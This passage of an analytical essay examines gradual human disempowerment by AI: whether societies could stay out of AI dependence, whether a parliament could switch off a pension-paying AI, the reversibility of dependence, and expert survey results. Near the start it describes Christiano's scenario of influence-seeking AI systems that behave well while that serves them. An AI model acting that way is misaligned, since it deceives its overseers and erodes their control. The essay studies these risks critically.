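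Christiano's essay describes a second, more sudden scenario, in which training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while that serves them and become part of important institutions. Then a war or natural disaster makes many of them fail at once, and people cannot recover because they can no longer run things without AI. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario also requires AI systems with goals of their own.

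### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy about as much and as slowly as electricity did. Researchers can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings so that each machine could have its own motor.

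They also expect people to stay in charge. They think that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. Audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access would let people control software that outperforms them at particular tasks.

The evidence on speed is mixed so far. The software company in He and colleagues' study doubled its output within a year, while driverless cars are forecast to have only a tiny share of the American market even in 2035. But slow adoption is a weak objection to a hypothesis about gradual change. It gives people more time to preserve fallback capacity, but that helps only if they use the time to do so.

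The disagreement about supervision matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that somebody has to tell an AI system what to do, but supervision can shrink too. At the same software company, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew. If AI systems also come to do most of the checking, the only work left for humans might be a few decisions about goals, made by a few people.

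Economists have a different reason to doubt that AI will leave people without useful work. Even if AI were better at everything, its owners would do best to use it where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. People could then find work, but it might not pay enough to live on. If an AI system decides a benefit claim for £1, nobody will pay a caseworker much more than £1 for the same work, so a caseworker who decides ten claims a day would earn about £10. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If that model is right, rising wages in the early years would not rule out a later collapse.

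Voters may also insist on human judges, jurors and members of parliament, however good the software gets, and they probably will for some offices. But if AI systems draft the bills and a member of parliament reads only AI summaries before voting, she has lost much of the work that made her seat powerful.

### Whether anyone could stay out

The argument that AI could become required rests on competition like that in the two-firm example, where each firm adopts AI although both would be better off if neither did. The same could happen to governments. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who studied rivalry between states and concluded that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

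However, governments often stop competition from making harmful practices compulsory. A factory owner who could save money by employing children can survive without doing so, because the law forbids her rivals to employ them too. Similarly, if a law reserved benefit decisions for people, no office in the country would have to automate those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that poorly controlled AI is often bad for business, citing self-driving cars, where Waymo has outlasted less careful competitors.

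A national law doesn't bind other nations. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up the economic gains from AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies will be those whose citizens have the least. This problem is serious for armies and export industries but much smaller for housing benefit, because a country would lose little ground to its rivals by paying clerks to decide claims. The pressure to use AI will therefore probably vary between institutions, and some could keep people in charge at modest expense.

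Fallback capacity also takes resources to maintain, and the studies of doctors and programmers leave it unclear how fast skills fade. But this capacity can start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues describe *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which students and employers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The shortage of radiologists that Froomkin and colleagues feared could then begin years before software was ready to do radiologists' work.

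Governments can prevent this by requiring practice, as they do for pilots, or exit plans, as the EU does for banks. Those rules protect against failures that everyone notices, such as a plane crash or a bank that cannot pay its depositors. When staff at a benefits office slowly forget how to assess claims, no similar event alarms the public, so legislators will feel less pressure to pay for prevention.

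### A parliament that cannot stop its pension system

Suppose an AI system pays every pension in a country. Parliament has the legal power to switch it off, but a month without payments would bring parliament down. Whether parliament has effective control depends on how long it would take to build an alternative and how much harm the system is doing.

Parliament doesn't have to switch the system off first. It can put up with the harm while officials build the alternative, and then switch the system off shortly before the alternative is ready. Let $R$ be the time needed to build the alternative, $D$ the time the country can bear the harm, and $T$ the time pensioners can go unpaid. Parliament can replace the system in time if

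$$R < D + T.$$

In this example, $T$ is one month. A system that sent pensions to thieves might be bearable for a week. One that underpaid one in fifty pensioners might be bearable for a year, and one that made rounding errors of a few pence might be bearable for five years. The table shows whether parliament could replace each system in time.

| Time to build an alternative | Harm bearable for a week | Harm bearable for a year | Harm bearable for five years |
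|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three years | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody can build one | No | No | No |

Parliament can lose control before anything goes wrong. Suppose a system pays pensions, and the only people who could build an alternative in two weeks retire on a Friday. Replacing their knowledge would take six months. On Monday the system pays pensions as well as before, but if it started sending money to thieves, parliament could no longer stop it in time. Legislators would probably not know that anything had changed.

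The loss could be temporary. If an alternative takes three years, the country may go through a miserable period and several governments, but it then regains control. It loses control of pensions for good only in the bottom row.

At little cost, officials could save a monthly list of every pensioner's payment and bank details where the system cannot alter it, then repeat last month's payments in an emergency. New pensioners would get nothing and some dead ones would still get paid, but most people would receive roughly the right amount. If that let the country manage for a year without the system, parliament could switch it off during a six-month rebuild, whatever harm it was doing.

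### Do states serve only the people they need?

Rich democracies already spend large sums on people who do not work. They pay pensions, educate children and care for people whose disabilities have always kept them from working. Much of this spending would be hard to explain if governments looked after only the people they needed.

Welfare states support people who do not work, but those people live among a working majority. Workers pay the taxes and can strike. They also have reason to support welfare, since they have parents and children of their own and expect to grow old. No welfare state has yet had to serve a population whose work was hardly needed, so existing ones do not show what would happen then.

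But besides having working relatives, pensioners can vote, and the right to vote does not depend on having a job. As long as officials obey election results, a government that neglects people who do not work can lose power. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI systems for advice on what to legislate and how. They also think protests would be less effective against a state that needed few people to police them, which overlaps with the earlier concern about coups.

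Oil-rich states are the nearest thing to a test of this argument, but researchers disagree about the result. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) re-examined the data and found that oil did hinder democracy from around 1980, after governments had taken most of the profits from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its workers and needs their labour. The evidence suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a great deal, and that a democracy can survive losing its need for taxpayers.

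Another way to protect people would be to give everyone shares in AI companies, so that they received profits directly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership may not be enough. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to industrialists. The aristocrats stayed comfortable for a long time, though, and many people would accept that outcome if the alternative was poverty.

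The argument assumes that institutions serve people fairly well to begin with, which Kulveit and colleagues assert more than they demonstrate. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded that average citizens had little independent influence over the outcome. If they are right, institutions may already respond badly to people before AI becomes widespread. People may also be less able to notice further decline, since the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023 in the OECD's survey of adult skills. Dependence could then set in faster than a model that assumes healthy institutions would predict.

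The evidence for this starting point is disputed. Alexander Branham and colleagues (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same policy questions, and that the rich got their way only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. The starting point also weakens the argument built on it. If institutions already neglect people whose work they need, being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and people would lose less if they were no longer needed. Their argument still holds if work gives people at least some protection that votes alone do not, which the history of strikes makes plausible.

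### AI that works for its users

Even if all this happened, people could still notice and agree to reverse it, perhaps with AI's help. If everyone had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, read every bill before parliament and negotiated on their behalf, citizens would have expert representation that only companies and the rich can afford today. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their own proposals.

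However, they do not think that aligning each system with its user would be enough. In the two-firm example, each firm could have an AI adviser that served it perfectly, and each adviser would still recommend adopting AI. The harm comes from the firms' situation, not from bad advice. An AI delegate can also bargain only with what its user has to offer. If nobody needs the user's work, taxes or consent, even a brilliant negotiator can do little for her.

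But the two firms fail to cooperate because neither can trust the other's promise. AI systems that could inspect each other's instructions, or carry out an agreement automatically, might make such promises credible. Citizens could use these systems in the same way to organise a boycott or a tax strike. That could help them keep their economic power if the systems arrive before they lose it, but afterwards they may have little left to withhold.

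Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### How hard dependence is to reverse

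In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers fifteen obstacles that could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided they had to. He sorts them by whether governments could undo them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that is very worried about advanced AI.

| Obstacle | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|
| AI companies' political influence | Reversible |
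| States refusing international inspection | Reversible |
| Societal dependence and public support for AI | Difficult |
| Advanced chips spreading too widely to track | Difficult |
| Methods that make training much cheaper | Almost impossible |
| Publication of a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, or make the world forget a better training method. But an office that depends on AI can hire and train people to do the work instead, even if that takes years.

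Barnett's categories are his own judgements, not measurements, and they concern a milder step than giving up AI. Under the plan he considers, governments would ban the training of more powerful models but let people continue using existing ones that are not dangerous, so the pension system could keep running. If dependence makes even this ban difficult, switching off systems already in use would presumably be harder.

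He also says dependence makes other obstacles worse. A society that relies on AI gives AI companies more political influence, which they can use to resist limits, and this deepens the reliance. He warns that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and that governments may discover one only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting early, with steps such as tracking advanced chips, which would cost little now.

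Societies have ended their dependence on harmful technologies before. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and by the early 1970s American drivers relied on leaded petrol almost everywhere. In the mid-1970s the US government required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, and carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which lead would ruin. Regulators then reduced the lead allowed in leaded petrol and for some years let refiners trade their allowances. The US banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

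People could keep driving while leaded fuel was phased out, because old cars could use it until they wore out and new ones used a substitute that worked about as well. The benefit was also easy to measure. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less of it. An office could replace an AI system with a particular fault in the same way, by moving new claims to a better system and letting the old one finish its cases.

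The comparison with leaded petrol fails if the problem is dependence on AI in general. Replacing AI would then require trained people, whereas replacing leaded petrol required changes to refineries. Officials could also regulate lead without using it, but a government withdrawing AI might need AI to draft the rules, check compliance and keep paying pensions in the meantime. A country that gave up AI might also become much weaker than its neighbours, which did not happen to countries that gave up leaded petrol.

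Leaded aviation fuel and asbestos suggest that dependence lasts longest where the substitute is worse or slow to install, even after people accept that the technology does harm. Most small piston aircraft still burn leaded fuel, because many of their engines need a high-octane petrol that refiners have struggled to make without lead. The US government aims to end its use by the end of 2030, more than half a century after it began removing lead from car fuel. In 2024, the United States banned the last type of asbestos still in use there, but gave some chlorine producers up to twelve years to convert their plants.

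### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki define *permanent human disempowerment* as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to restore it. People could be alive and prosperous in such a state. A loss of control that ended after thirty years would not meet the definition.

One way a loss could become permanent is for the task of rebuilding to grow as fast as people work on it. Suppose an alternative to the pension system would take three years to build today, but the system changes so quickly that each year adds half a year of work. Officials finish in

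$$\frac{3}{1-0.5} = 6 \text{ years.}$$

If each year of changes to an AI system added a full year to the work of replacing it, the people replacing it would never finish. A country in that position would have to stop the system from changing before it could replace it, which is one reason to give legislators power over updates as well as the power to shut the system down.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes depended on human soldiers and workers, so they eventually fell apart if they failed to meet basic human needs. Institutions that relied on AI instead might survive however badly people fared.

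AI currently depends on many people to mine metals, make chips, maintain power stations and repair data centres. If they stopped working, AI systems would stop too, so people can still collectively shut AI down. Doing so would hurt everyone who depended on those systems, but general strikes also hurt the workers who take part, and they have sometimes brought down governments. For the loss of control to be permanent, either machines would have to take over this physical work as well, or the harm from stopping would have to remain more than people would accept. The first would require robots far more capable and numerous than today's. The second is possible without them, but it rests on the strong assumption that no future generation would accept a few terrible years to regain control.

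### What risk specialists expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

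To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Each did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual and once assuming that they took cost-effective precautions. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

Two of the 24 risks are close to this subject. *Overreliance and unsafe use* covers people who trust or depend on AI too much, including those who become emotionally attached to chatbots. *Loss of human agency and autonomy* covers people who hand key decisions to AI systems or have less control because of them. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale did not fully capture, or that risks outside their own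 field seemed more vivid to them.

The scale was poorly suited to gradual disempowerment because it covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but not the loss of control over institutions in general. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture a security disaster than a slow social change. Five years is also short for a process that might take decades.

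On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a country could suffer that without losing control of anything. The panelists were also AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did.

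The experts' written comments come closer to the argument about dependence. One expected society to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not "just turn it off" and look for the fault. Another, writing about the loss of human agency, put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions, reasoning that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment.
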